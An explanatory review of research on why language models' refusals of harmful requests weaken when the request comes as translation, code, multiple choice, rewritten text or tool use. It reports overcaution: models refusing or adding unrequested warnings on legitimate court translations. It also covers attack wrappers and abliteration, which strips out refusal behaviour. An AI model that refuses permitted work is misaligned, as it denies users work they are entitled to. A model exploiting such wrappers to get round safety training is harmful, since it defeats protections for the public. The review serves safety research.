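# Training language models to refuse harmful requests in any task format

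## Why refusals weaken when the task format changes

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first pretrain it on a huge and varied collection of text, from which it learns languages, programming and many facts. They then use a much smaller set of examples and ratings to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions, a stage called post-training. This includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline requests that would help somebody do harm.

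Refusal training often fails to carry over from one kind of task to another. A model that declines a harmful question in a chat window may comply when the same request comes as a text to translate, a document to summarise, a program to finish or a job to carry out with software tools. Researchers have proposed using a wider range of training examples, training the model to reason about safety rules before it answers, training on the model's internal states, and adding separate classifiers that check its output. Which of these should work depends on why refusals fail to carry over.

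### Refusal training

Refusal training further trains (fine-tunes) an existing model on examples that pair harmful requests with direct refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits such a refusal into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale specific to the request, such as its illegality or risk of physical harm. The safety training data also include harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model learns when not to refuse.

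Many developers train on pairs of responses instead of single ones. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, use a common version called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For each request $x$ the data hold a safe response $y^+$ and an unsafe response $y^-$, and training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

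Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability under a fixed reference copy, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is kept close to the reference copy. The quantity shrinks as the safe response gains probability and the unsafe one loses it. Every term depends on the request $x$, so training acts directly only on the requests in the data, and the model's response to a request in another form depends on how that training generalizes.

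Preference labels also don't always separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Kumar and colleagues checked two popular public datasets before using them. In one, 82.2% of the "preferred" responses were unsafe, because the label meant only that they were the safer of two. In the other, 87.2% of the "rejected" responses were safe.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes another weakness of refusal training, which is that the model learns to make a yes-or-no judgement about the user's request, with little attention to what would make an answer unsafe. In the paper's example, o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, fully answered a technical question that gave no sign of bad intent, then flatly refused a request for the same information in more suspicious wording. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a reward that multiplies the answer's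 safety score by its helpfulness score, so a clearly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is.

### One request in four wrappers

A wrapper, or task format, is the task in which a user places a request. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a mild request as its running example, a question about which tools a person would need to cut down a stop sign. The same request can take at least four forms.

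- **Chat question.** The user simply asks which tools would do it.
- **Translation.** The user pastes in a Spanish paragraph about cutting down stop signs and asks for it in English.
- **Code.** The user asks the model to complete a short program that prints the list of tools.
- **Tool use.** The user asks an assistant connected to an online shop to order whatever the job requires. The assistant acts through tool calls, which are structured commands to outside software.

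The purpose is the same each time, but the model's contribution differs. In the translation, the user already has the content, while in the shopping job the model acts in the world. A refusal is a normal reply in conversation, but it has no obvious place when the expected output is a translation, a finished program or a tool call. Refusals do weaken both on document tasks and in agents, which are models that work through tools over many steps.

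### Measuring the failure

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful response. Lower is safer. An "attack" can be a plain question with no trickery.

Measured attack success rates depend on which evaluator judges the responses. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic evaluators over the same 1,040 responses from two models. The evaluators gave attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Some evaluators counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, while others counted only text that could plausibly cause harm. One evaluator flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs, and two disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers and found that only five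 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. In their 2023 experiments, Wei and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 94% of 32 requests with their best single method, and on 100% when they counted a request as a success if any of 28 methods worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, conclude that two rates are comparable only when they estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures those quantities validly. Comparability therefore depends on the kind of request, the definition of success and the test conditions. This makes a change within one study, under one judge, better evidence than a difference between two studies.

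The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. An attack can also fail because the model misunderstands the request, drifts off the subject or gives a harmless partial answer, so subtracting the attack success rate from 100% doesn't give the refusal rate. A high refusal rate also doesn't prove good judgement. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared 18 frontier models on biological research prompts at several levels of risk, and the model that best distinguished between the levels ranked only seventh in overall refusal rate.

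Over-refusal means refusing an acceptable request. Testers look for it with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, includes an extreme case. K2-V2 70B Instruct, one of the comparison models, scored 99.6% on harmful prompts written to slip past safety training, but 5.7% on harmless prompts from the same benchmark. Judged on the harmful prompts alone, it would look like the best model in the table. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models that scored higher on safety also tended to over-refuse more often, with a correlation of 0.836, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Any remedy that increases refusals in a task format therefore also needs testing on harmless tasks in that format.

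Out-of-distribution testing means testing a model on material unlike its training data, which can mean new requests in a known format or known requests in a new format. Kumar and colleagues tested new requests, using harmful ones from benchmarks outside their training set. Ordering the training pairs from easy to hard cut harmful responses on those benchmarks by 13.6 percentage points. Since the requests still arrived as ordinary prompts, this result doesn't show how the model would respond to a known request in a new format.

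*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) is an early experiment of the latter kind. It presented each of 1,442 harmful queries as an open question, a multiple-choice question and a request to judge whether a given answer was safe. Most of the 13 models, all from 2024 or before, did well on the open questions and worse on the other two tasks. The results are not quite comparable, because a model that picks the worse of two answers has failed to recognize harm but has not written anything harmful.

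Strictly speaking, a task format is unseen only if it did not appear in the tested model's safety training. Outsiders can seldom confirm this for commercial models because developers rarely publish their safety data.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed the two explanations that most later work repeats, one of which they call competing objectives. A model is trained to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and in some tasks these objectives conflict. When a model is asked to translate harmful text, a faithful and complete translation follows the instruction and is also the most likely continuation, so only the safety training pushes the model towards refusing. Whether it refuses then depends on how strongly each part of its training has shaped its behaviour on that kind of task.

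Researchers tested the idea on GPT-4, using the same 32 requests in each condition. When the requests were made directly, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer 3% of the time. Adding instructions that made a refusal awkward to phrase raised the figure to 25%, and reversing the sense of those instructions lowered it to zero. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not just the presence of extra text around the request. The 2023 version of GPT-4 is now outdated, but more recent experiments point the same way.

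In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful requests in Chinese and English and put each to 14 models in seven formats, from an open question to multiple-choice forms with no option to decline. On the Chinese set, the attack success rate rose from 1.0% to 31.0% for GPT-4o and from 0.0% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but reached only 1.7% for GPT-5 and 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. Picking a bad option is a fairly minor harm, so Chen and colleagues also counted only the responses that contained usable harmful detail. Averaged over the models, that stricter rate rose from 4.7% to 53.4%.

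Adding an explicit option to refuse brought the rate of harmful compliance back to nearly zero in several of the stronger models. This fits the competing-objectives explanation well, since those models could still decline when the format allowed it. The explanation fits less neatly with the finding that, for many models, the rate dropped again when the format demanded a concrete procedure, perhaps because the harm was then harder to miss. The seven formats also differed in how forcefully they instructed the model, so Chen and colleagues present their results as evidence about behaviour and do not claim to have isolated a cause.

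Mismatched generalization is the other explanation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns to handle some formats in which it was never trained to refuse. It answers harmful requests in those formats competently, without the restraint it shows elsewhere. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read them, so 91% of its responses were unclear and 3% were harmful. The more capable GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% because it could read them.

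From this they argued that scale alone would solve neither problem. A larger model learns more formats, and safety training has to cover each of them. The conflict between objectives comes from what the training rewards, whatever the size of the model.

In practice the explanations are hard to separate. Both predict that refusals will fail on multiple-choice questions, which leave little room for a refusal and are probably also rare in safety data. As Mou and colleagues point out, developers design that data for open-ended answers. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a prominent hypothesis and said the specific reasons for such failures remain insufficiently understood. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training on refusals in the new format should fix missing coverage, but a conflict of aims requires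 training that changes how the model weighs a finished task against a safe one.

### A controlled test with rewritten text

Ordinary formats such as translation and code are poorly suited to testing why refusals weaken, because outsiders may not know how many refusals in those formats a model saw in training. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* by inventing a format. They rewrote text by a fixed mechanical rule that changes its appearance but keeps all its content, so anyone with the rule can restore the original exactly. Models cannot work in this format at first, so the researchers taught it to them either by fine-tuning or by in-context learning, which means putting worked examples in the prompt without changing the model.

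The researchers chose the rule without regard to whether it would produce harmful answers, and used the same rule for harmless and harmful tests. They then gave each adapted model the same questions in ordinary and transformed text. To measure utility, or how well the model still did useful work, they used 100 questions from each of three standard tests: MMLU (broad knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). To measure harm, they used 100 requests from AdvBench, a common set of harmful instructions. They restored the transformed responses to English, and two other language models scored every response from 1 to 5. A response counted as harmful only if both models gave it at least 3.

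| Model | How it learned the format | Harmful examples in the adaptation data | Harmful responses, ordinary text | Harmful responses, transformed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Fine-tuning | 10% | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 10% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | None | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Examples in the prompt | 10% | 2.3% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Examples in the prompt | None | 1% | 11% |
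| Claude 4 Sonnet | Examples in the prompt | 10% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Examples in the prompt | None | 0% | 28% |

Utility changed much less. With transformed text, GPT-4.1 mini's MMLU score fell from 62.7% to 53.0%, but its scores on the other two tests rose slightly. Gemini 3 Flash's scores changed by no more than 7.3 points on any of the three. Claude 4 Sonnet still scored high in science and arithmetic but lost more on MMLU, where, according to Li and colleagues, it often did not give a definite answer.

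Exam questions are rather different from harmful instructions, so Li and colleagues ran a closer comparison. They rewrote 100 AdvBench requests, changing only the harmful aim. For example, a request for an article on trafficking endangered species became a request for one on protecting them. Across four fine-tuned models, transforming the text lowered success on the harmless versions by 0.7 to 4.4 points and raised the rate of harmful responses to the original requests by 51 to 64 points.

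The third column of the table calls for more caution because a tenth of the adaptation data in the headline runs consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers, which in itself trains, or at least prompts, the model towards harm. Without those examples, the rate for Gemini 3 Flash fell from 43.0% to 11%, so they seem to account for much of the headline figure. The rate for Claude 4 Sonnet instead rose from 12.0% to 28%, and the study gives no clear reason. The gap between ordinary and transformed text appears in every run without harmful examples, but its size varies.

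The clearest evidence for mismatched generalization comes from an experiment on Llama 3 8B. In the harmless-only version, 40.3% of responses in transformed text were harmful. Li and colleagues then added examples of refusals to the adaptation data. Refusals in ordinary English lowered the rate only to 38.3%, while the same refusals in the transformed format lowered it to 8.3% with little change in utility. In a separate run, the model had to write the request out in plain English before answering, and the rate fell to 14.3%. The model could still refuse, but the new format did not reliably trigger refusals.

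Measurements inside the model support this. Each layer of a language model encodes the text it is processing as a vector of numbers. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using these vectors. In the middle layers, it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 99% of the time on ordinary text, but only about 80% of the time on transformed text. When they copied parts of the model's internal activity from the plain version of a request into its processing of the transformed version, harmful responses fell from 52% to 2%. So the model still encodes a signal of harm when it processes transformed text, but the signal is weaker, and this is at least part of the reason refusals weaken.

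These results don't give a failure rate for translation, code or tool use, because the models first had to learn an artificial format. On ordinary text, that training raised GPT-4.1 mini's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 13.3% and lowered its MMLU score from 79.3% to 62.7%. The "small" loss of utility compares two conditions of the already altered model. Commercial systems also have filters that outsiders cannot see. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with only 1% of transformed harmful requests and refused 70% of them in plain English, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty replies. Such results show that the product as a whole stopped the request, but they reveal little about how far the model's own refusals extend.

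The order of learning also differs. In this experiment, the models learned the format after their safety training, so they could not have learned to refuse requests in that format during the training. A model can already translate and write code when refusal training begins, so the refusals it learns from chat may carry over to those tasks, at least partly.

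## What a model should do with harmful text inside an ordinary task

Before developers can train a model to refuse translation or summarising requests, they have to decide which ones it should refuse. The right response to a harmful question in chat is fairly clear, but researchers disagree about whether a model should translate an extremist pamphlet into French when a user pastes it in and asks. Some of their tests score the same response in opposite ways.

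### The case for refusing and the case for translating

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, count it as a failure when a model translates harmful text. They hold the model to the standard of a human professional. As they read it, the ethics code of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They also cite the case of a man convicted of supporting Al Qaeda, partly by translating terrorist books and videos. Finally, they argue that translation spreads harm, since a text on how to bully people reaches new readers once it is available in French.

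One test paired 1,357 harmful passages, each about 311 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, with nine routine tasks. On average, the nine models tested gave harmful responses for 51.2% of the passages when translating, 40.0% when summarising and 31.9% when polishing the text. Across all nine tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 35.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 38.9%, both higher than the much older GPT-4 Turbo at 21.7%. An OpenAI moderation classifier judged the responses by their content, so a faithful translation of a harmful passage would normally count as harmful even if the user could read the original.

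Models can also refuse legitimate work, which is a problem for the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Its staff use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries, and criminal rulings often describe violent and sexual offences in detail. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) treats a refusal in this setting as a clear error. It also treats an added warning about the content as an error, because staff could take it as an attempt to influence how they see the case.

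Wuhrmann and colleagues built 5,200 prompts from 100 passages in public rulings and ran them on five models with downloadable weights. GPT-OSS 20B refused 14.7% of the summary requests and 7.0% of the translation requests, and Llama 3.3 70B refused 7.2% and 6.4%. The other three almost never refused, but one of them, Gemma 4 31B, added a warning to 26.5% of its translations, which a count of refusals would miss. About 27% of the variation in whether a model refused or added a warning came from random sampling on the same prompt.

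Content moderation is another reason to translate harmful text. Some systems translate foreign-language posts into English before passing them to an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) points out that when the translating model refuses, the toxic post never reaches the classifier.

In the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells models to comply with limited requests to translate, summarise, classify or reformat text that the user has supplied, even if they would not be allowed to write that text themselves. OpenAI reasons that transforming the text adds little risk because the user already has it, and that many simpler tools can do the same job. The model may not add new disallowed content, fill in missing parts or correct instructions meant for a harmful purpose. The permission covers only information, so a model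 may not carry out a prohibited action on the grounds that it is "translating" the user's text. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the changes listed for August 2026 in its *Model Release Notes* do not mention this rule.

The permission does not extend to sexual content involving minors, which the model may not transform under any circumstances, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of an earlier 2025 version of the spec in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A court's account of a crime is presumably different, but a model could easily confuse the two, and 89% of the Swiss passages fell into a category that covers sexual content and minors.

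### Whether the output adds anything

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of texts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) treats a refusal to translate as over-refusal. One of its examples is a request to translate into French a question about making a poisonous gas, and the output would still be a question. Chu and colleagues used complete harmful answers, whose translations may contain usable instructions. A model could do well on both tests by translating the question and refusing to translate the answers.

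It therefore helps to ask what the task gives the user that they did not already have. A labelling task gives them almost nothing new. A model that marks a violent sentence as "negative" or tags its nouns and verbs gives nobody a new ability, and a refusal only gets in the way of moderators and researchers. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model that Maskey and colleagues studied, nevertheless refused 27.7% of the harmless-task prompts for sentiment analysis and 24.0% of those for keywords, but only 1.6% for tagging parts of speech.

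Translation, summarising and polishing mostly repeat what the user already has. Chu and colleagues scored how closely the harmful responses followed the supplied text, and all three tasks averaged above 4.9 out of 5, so the models were adding very little. Whether repetition is harmless depends on the reader. The Swiss court's staff already know the languages they work in, so OpenAI's first argument is strong in their case. A user who cannot read the original gains something from a translation, and in that case OpenAI has to rely more on the argument that other tools would translate the text anyway.

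Other tasks require the model to supply part of the harm itself, by extending a harmful passage, repairing faulty instructions, finishing a program or acting through tools. The two camps mostly agree that the model should decline these tasks. Maskey and colleagues, for example, count a refusal to continue a harmful passage as defensible because the output is new, open-ended text. When Chu and colleagues asked models to extend the passage, the harmful response rate averaged 26.8% over all models and was 35.4% for GPT-5.2. Some of those responses probably also broke OpenAI's rule, although the classifier did not separate text the model added from text it copied.

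### The refusal direction, and why over-refusals differ by task

Weakening a model's refusals in general, to stop it from refusing too much in ordinary tasks, also removes refusals that it should keep. Maskey and colleagues examined why this happens.

They used a difference-in-means direction, which summarises how two groups of requests differ inside the model. For layer $\ell$, the researchers averaged the internal representations (the vectors that encode the text) of harmful requests that the model had refused, and subtracted the average for harmless requests that it had answered:

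$$r_\ell=\mu_\ell^{\text{harmful, refused}}-\mu_\ell^{\text{harmless, answered}}$$

The result is the refusal direction. To test whether it affects behaviour, they removed it from the model's processing. If $h$ is the vector for a piece of text and $\hat r_\ell$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the operation is

$$h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot\hat r_\ell)\,\hat r_\ell$$

The product $h\cdot\hat r_\ell$ measures how far the vector points along the refusal direction. Subtracting that part leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. With the direction taken from layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, the subtraction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% and raised the attack success rate from 32% to 80%. The model refused none of the plainly harmless requests before or after. A single direction therefore controls a large part of the model's refusals, as Arditi and colleagues first reported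 in 2024.

Maskey and colleagues then calculated a second direction, for over-refusals, by replacing the refused harmful requests in the formula with refused harmless ones. They also compared the directions for separate tasks. The directions for harmful refusals were much the same across tasks, and the best single direction accounted for 79.7% of the set. For over-refusals, the best single direction accounted for only 46.9%. In the middle layers, the model's representations were grouped mainly by task, and a wrongly refused translation lay close to completed translations and far from refused harmful requests.

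In a second steering test, removing the general refusal direction lowered over-refusals from 55% to 25%, but lowered correct refusals even more, from 65% to 20%. Adjusting the representations separately for each task lowered over-refusals from 55% to zero and correct refusals from 65% to 30%. The second method is more selective, but it still eliminated more than half of the correct refusals, so it would hardly be safe to use by itself.

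These results may not generalize far. The difference between the two kinds of refusal was large only on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best single direction accounted for 78.9% of the harmful-refusal directions and 74.6% of the over-refusal directions. On Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 73.5% and 67.3%. All three models are small, and each steering figure comes from a single run. In the original five tasks, all 48 over-refusals came from sentiment analysis and translation. A larger set of twelve tasks produced 233 over-refusals, 155 of them from keyword identification.

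The harmful and harmless texts also came from different datasets, so they differ in style and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of refusal apart almost perfectly from the first layer on, but Maskey and colleagues say this may reflect those surface differences. The steering test is better evidence because it changes what the model does, but it cannot show that the direction represents only harm.

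Two further limits follow from the formula. The direction is computed from harmful requests that the model *refused*, so it shows that refusals look alike across tasks. It doesn't explain why a model fails to refuse a harmful request in an unfamiliar format, which is the failure Li and colleagues studied with rewritten text. The over-refusal direction also depends on judging the translation of a harmful sentence to be legitimate. Someone who accepts the professional standard proposed by Chu and colleagues would group some of those refusals with the refusals of harmful requests, and might find a different pattern.

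Wuhrmann and colleagues tried the general remedy on the court's material. They permanently removed refusal directions from Llama 3.3 70B, a procedure called abliteration, and refusals on their benchmark fell from 6.8% to zero. This result was more complete than the one on Llama-3.1-8B, but they had tuned the procedure using 50 refused prompts similar to the court's. Again, the altered model became much more willing to answer harmful requests. In a smaller test, using a one-sentence system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) to tell the model it worked for a court halved the refusal rate without changing the model.

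Changes to the safety data can also reduce over-refusal, at least for questions in chat. *Refuse without Refusal* compared models trained on complete refusals, which include a stock apology and a rationale, with models trained on the rationale alone. The rationale-only version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of the harmless but alarming questions in one benchmark, up from 39%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Over-refusal probably fell because stock refusals teach a model to react to frightening words. Sensitive text pasted into a harmless task is full of such words, so the same change would plausibly help there, but the experiment did not include pasted documents.

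### Safe-completion training

GPT-5's combined reward for safety and helpfulness comes from safe-completion training, which favours the most useful answer that stays within the safety policy. Yuan and colleagues describe two stages of this training.

The first stage uses written examples. The developers give a reasoning model a safety-related prompt along with the relevant policy and have it work out a response. The model must choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers a useful alternative. Another model, also given the policy, filters out examples with unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train on the remaining examples, so that the trained model learns to apply the policy without being shown it. This stage builds on deliberative alignment, OpenAI's earlier method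 of teaching a model to reason over a safety policy.

In the second stage, the model writes its own responses and reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring ones more likely. One grader gives response $i$ a safety score $s_i$ and another a helpfulness score $h_i$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r_i=h_i\cdot s_i$$

Suppose a response contains complete instructions for something dangerous, with $h=1$ and $s=0$. Its reward is the product of the two scores, which is zero. A bare refusal might get $s=1$ and $h=0.1$, for a reward of 0.1, while a response that explains the risk and suggests a lawful alternative might get $s=1$ and $h=0.6$, for a reward of 0.6. These numbers are only illustrative. If the developers added the scores instead, a very helpful and very dangerous answer could earn as much as a safe but useless one. Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such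 as a clear explanation of why the model will not go further, so a response can earn a reward even when the model can't do what the user asked.

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The rule used to depend on whether the user seemed to be asking for advice on wrongdoing, but now depends on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. For instance, the model may broadly describe common methods of car theft but may not give detailed guidance. It must still refuse if the user states a clear aim to do harm, even when the information itself would be acceptable.

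Yuan and colleagues compared the refusal-trained o3 with GPT-5 Thinking on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5's share of safe responses was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Its unsafe responses were also less harmful on a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, where 14.7% of them posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

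GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so a second comparison is better evidence about the method. The researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for illicit help. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher on a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, partly because a bare refusal gets the lowest score on that scale. However, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They also found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%.

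### Does judging the output reduce the effect of the wrapper?

Training that grades a model's output should in principle work in any task format. Dangerous instructions contain the same information in an essay, a translation or the comments of a program, so a grader can give all three the same low score. A safe completion may also fit tasks where a refusal has no natural place. For example, a model can summarise the harmless part of a report or write a program without its dangerous function.

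But the graders work only during training. The finished model has to apply what it learned without them, and if the training prompts were mostly chat questions, what it learned may transfer to other formats no better than refusals do. An output classifier avoids this problem because it checks responses while the model is in use. Tool use adds another problem because, in the published description, both graders score the prompt and the final response, but an agent may do the damage in an earlier tool call and end with a harmless sentence.

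Judging the output doesn't settle the dispute about translation either, because a grader that looks only at the words would penalise an accurate translation of a court ruling that describes violence. To grade that translation fairly, it needs a policy that considers what the user already had, so it has to look at the task as well.

Yuan and colleagues broke down their results by intent and type of harm, but not by task format. The closest test is *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which varied the user's intent and wording but kept the underlying task the same. It tested 20 models on five versions of a dual-use request for each of 115 tasks. On average, models responded safely to all five versions for only 53.2% of tasks and unsafely to all five for 21.4%. For the other 25.4%, the outcome changed with the wording. If paraphrasing a request can change the outcome that often,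 changing the task format could well do the same.

The study also suggests that keeping an answer general doesn't reliably make it safe. An automatic grader judged 58.1% of answers unsafe when models stayed on the risky topic but kept to a high level, compared with 18.7% when they first turned the request into a safer task and answered that. To find out where models went wrong, Uppaal and colleagues gave them the prompts they had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it could recognise the risk even though its original answer had included unsafe detail.

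Results on image-based tasks are similarly discouraging. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, the GPT-5 family had the highest average rate of safe completion, at only 7.9%. GPT-5-Nano did best at 12.9%, but its behaviour was the least stable when testers made small changes to the input.

Comparisons between existing models don't show whether safe-completion training makes a model's behaviour depend less on the task format. GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o on the multiple-choice formats that Chen and colleagues used, but GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-4 Turbo when Chu and colleagues placed harmful passages in ordinary tasks. The second result may partly reflect OpenAI's decision to allow translation and summarising, and in both cases the models differ in much more than their safety training. A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would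 take the two versions of the smaller model that Yuan and colleagues trained and give both the same harmful requests as chat questions, translations, programs and tool-use jobs, along with harmless tasks in each format.

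## Adding document-processing, code and other task formats to the safety data

Early safety-trained models were much more likely to summarise a harmful document than to translate it. In *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) gave Llama 2 models the same harmful documents with seven ordinary language tasks. They recorded the process rate, the share of documents a model works on instead of refusing. On 1,000 documents on a wide range of topics, Llama 2 7B summarised 31.6% and translated 10.1%. On the 1,000 documents that an automatic scorer rated most toxic, the figures were 17.4% and 2.3%. Google's Gemini Pro summarised 28 of 100 documents and translated 4.

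Fu and colleagues suspect that the safety data were too narrow. Models learn to summarise and translate during instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches them to follow instructions, but the public safety datasets of the time consisted of questions and chat. Consistent with this, the models processed long harmful documents more often than short ones in most tasks. The explanation is incomplete, because translation was the safest task even though those datasets did not include it either.

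If models comply with harmful requests in some task formats because the safety data lacks those formats, the simplest remedy is to add them. Developers attach harmful text to many task instructions, pair each resulting prompt with a refusal, and mix in harmless examples. Researchers disagree about whether a model should refuse to summarise or translate harmful text, but the procedure is the same for any task in which a developer wants refusals. Nobody can list every task a user might invent, so the remedy depends on the model also refusing harmful requests in tasks that the data doesn't include.

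### Training on one task and testing on four others

Several of the same researchers tested this in *Cross-Task Defense* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). They collected 2,000 harmful documents averaging about 700 tokens. A safety-trained Llama 2 model wrote the refusals, so each one addressed its own document instead of repeating a stock phrase. The harmless data was 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers.

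Let $a$ be a task instruction, $x^-$ a harmful document and $y^-$ the refusal, and let $x^+$ and $y^+$ be a harmless request and its helpful answer. With $M$ harmless examples and $N$ refusals, single-task training maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p(y_i^+|x_i^+)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i^-|a,x_i^-)$$

The first sum grows as the model gives more probability to the helpful answers, and the second as it gives more probability to the refusals. (The loss is the same expression with a minus sign.) Every refusal in the second sum belongs to the same task, such as summarising. Mixed-task training keeps the first sum but spreads the refusals over $k$ tasks, with $B$ refusals for each. If $a_t$ is the instruction for task $t$, the second sum becomes

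$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\log p(y_n^-|a_t,x_n^-)$$

Fu and colleagues used five tasks: summarising, translation, sentiment analysis, case conversion (restoring capital letters to lower-case text) and next-sentence prediction. Mixed runs drew equally on all five, so a run with 500 refusals had 100 per task. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 on 10 to 2,000 refusals, and tested them on 100 harmful documents with differently worded instructions.

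The table gives the process rates for Llama 2 after training on a single task, where lower rates are safer. Each column is for one training task, and each figure is an average over the four other tasks.

| Refusals in training | Summarising | Translation | Sentiment analysis | Case conversion | Next-sentence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.5% | 93.0% | 94.3% | 93.8% | 97.3% |
| 100 | 55.3% | 67.8% | 73.3% | 70.8% | 59.3% |
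| 500 | 38.0% | 54.3% | 54.8% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| 1,000 | 47.0% | 51.0% | 66.8% | 67.0% | 55.5% |
| 2,000 | 46.3% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 65.3% | 59.0% |

In the row for 500 refusals, the model that had learned to refuse only harmful summaries did best, but it still processed 38.0% of the harmful documents in the other four tasks, or about 152 of 400 attempts. A model trained on case conversion processed 59.5%, or 238 of 400. Refusals therefore carry over partly to tasks absent from the training data, and the choice of training task makes a large difference.

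Fu and colleagues conclude that developers should start with the most vulnerable task, which was summarising in the 2023 study. The Llama 2 results fit this advice, since summarising gives the lowest figure in every row with 100 or more refusals. The Llama 1 results fit it poorly. With 500 refusals, summarising was the worst choice, at 57.5%, compared with 34.5% for next-sentence prediction. It was the best choice only with 2,000 refusals. The columns are not perfectly comparable, because each excludes a different task from the test.

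The fine-tuned models evidently had few working refusals to build on. With ten refusals in the data, both models processed more than 90% of the harmful documents, whereas the safety-trained Llama 2 in the 2023 study summarised only about a third of the collection these documents came from. The experiment therefore shows how a newly taught refusal spreads, but doesn't measure how much a few extra tasks would add to a model that already refuses well in chat.

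### Why more refusals did not always help

Increasing the number of summarising refusals in the training data from 500 to 2,000 made Llama 2 less safe on the other tasks, where the share of harmful documents it processed rose from 38.0% to 46.3%. Adding case-conversion refusals had a similar effect on case conversion itself. Llama 2 still processed 75% of harmful documents after training on 500 of these refusals, and 85% after 2,000.

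One likely reason is that the extra examples repeated the same task with new documents. They could teach the model more about which documents are harmful, but nothing about other instructions, and they may have tied refusal more closely to one kind of request. Results from mixed training give this idea some support. When the 500 refusals covered all five tasks, with only 100 for case conversion, the process rate for case conversion fell to 30%, far below the rate after training on 500 case-conversion refusals.

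Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the rate under mixed training also rose again, to 52% with 1,000 refusals and 58% with 2,000. Fu and colleagues attribute the general pattern to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Some of the change may also be noise, since each figure comes from 100 documents and apparently a single training run.

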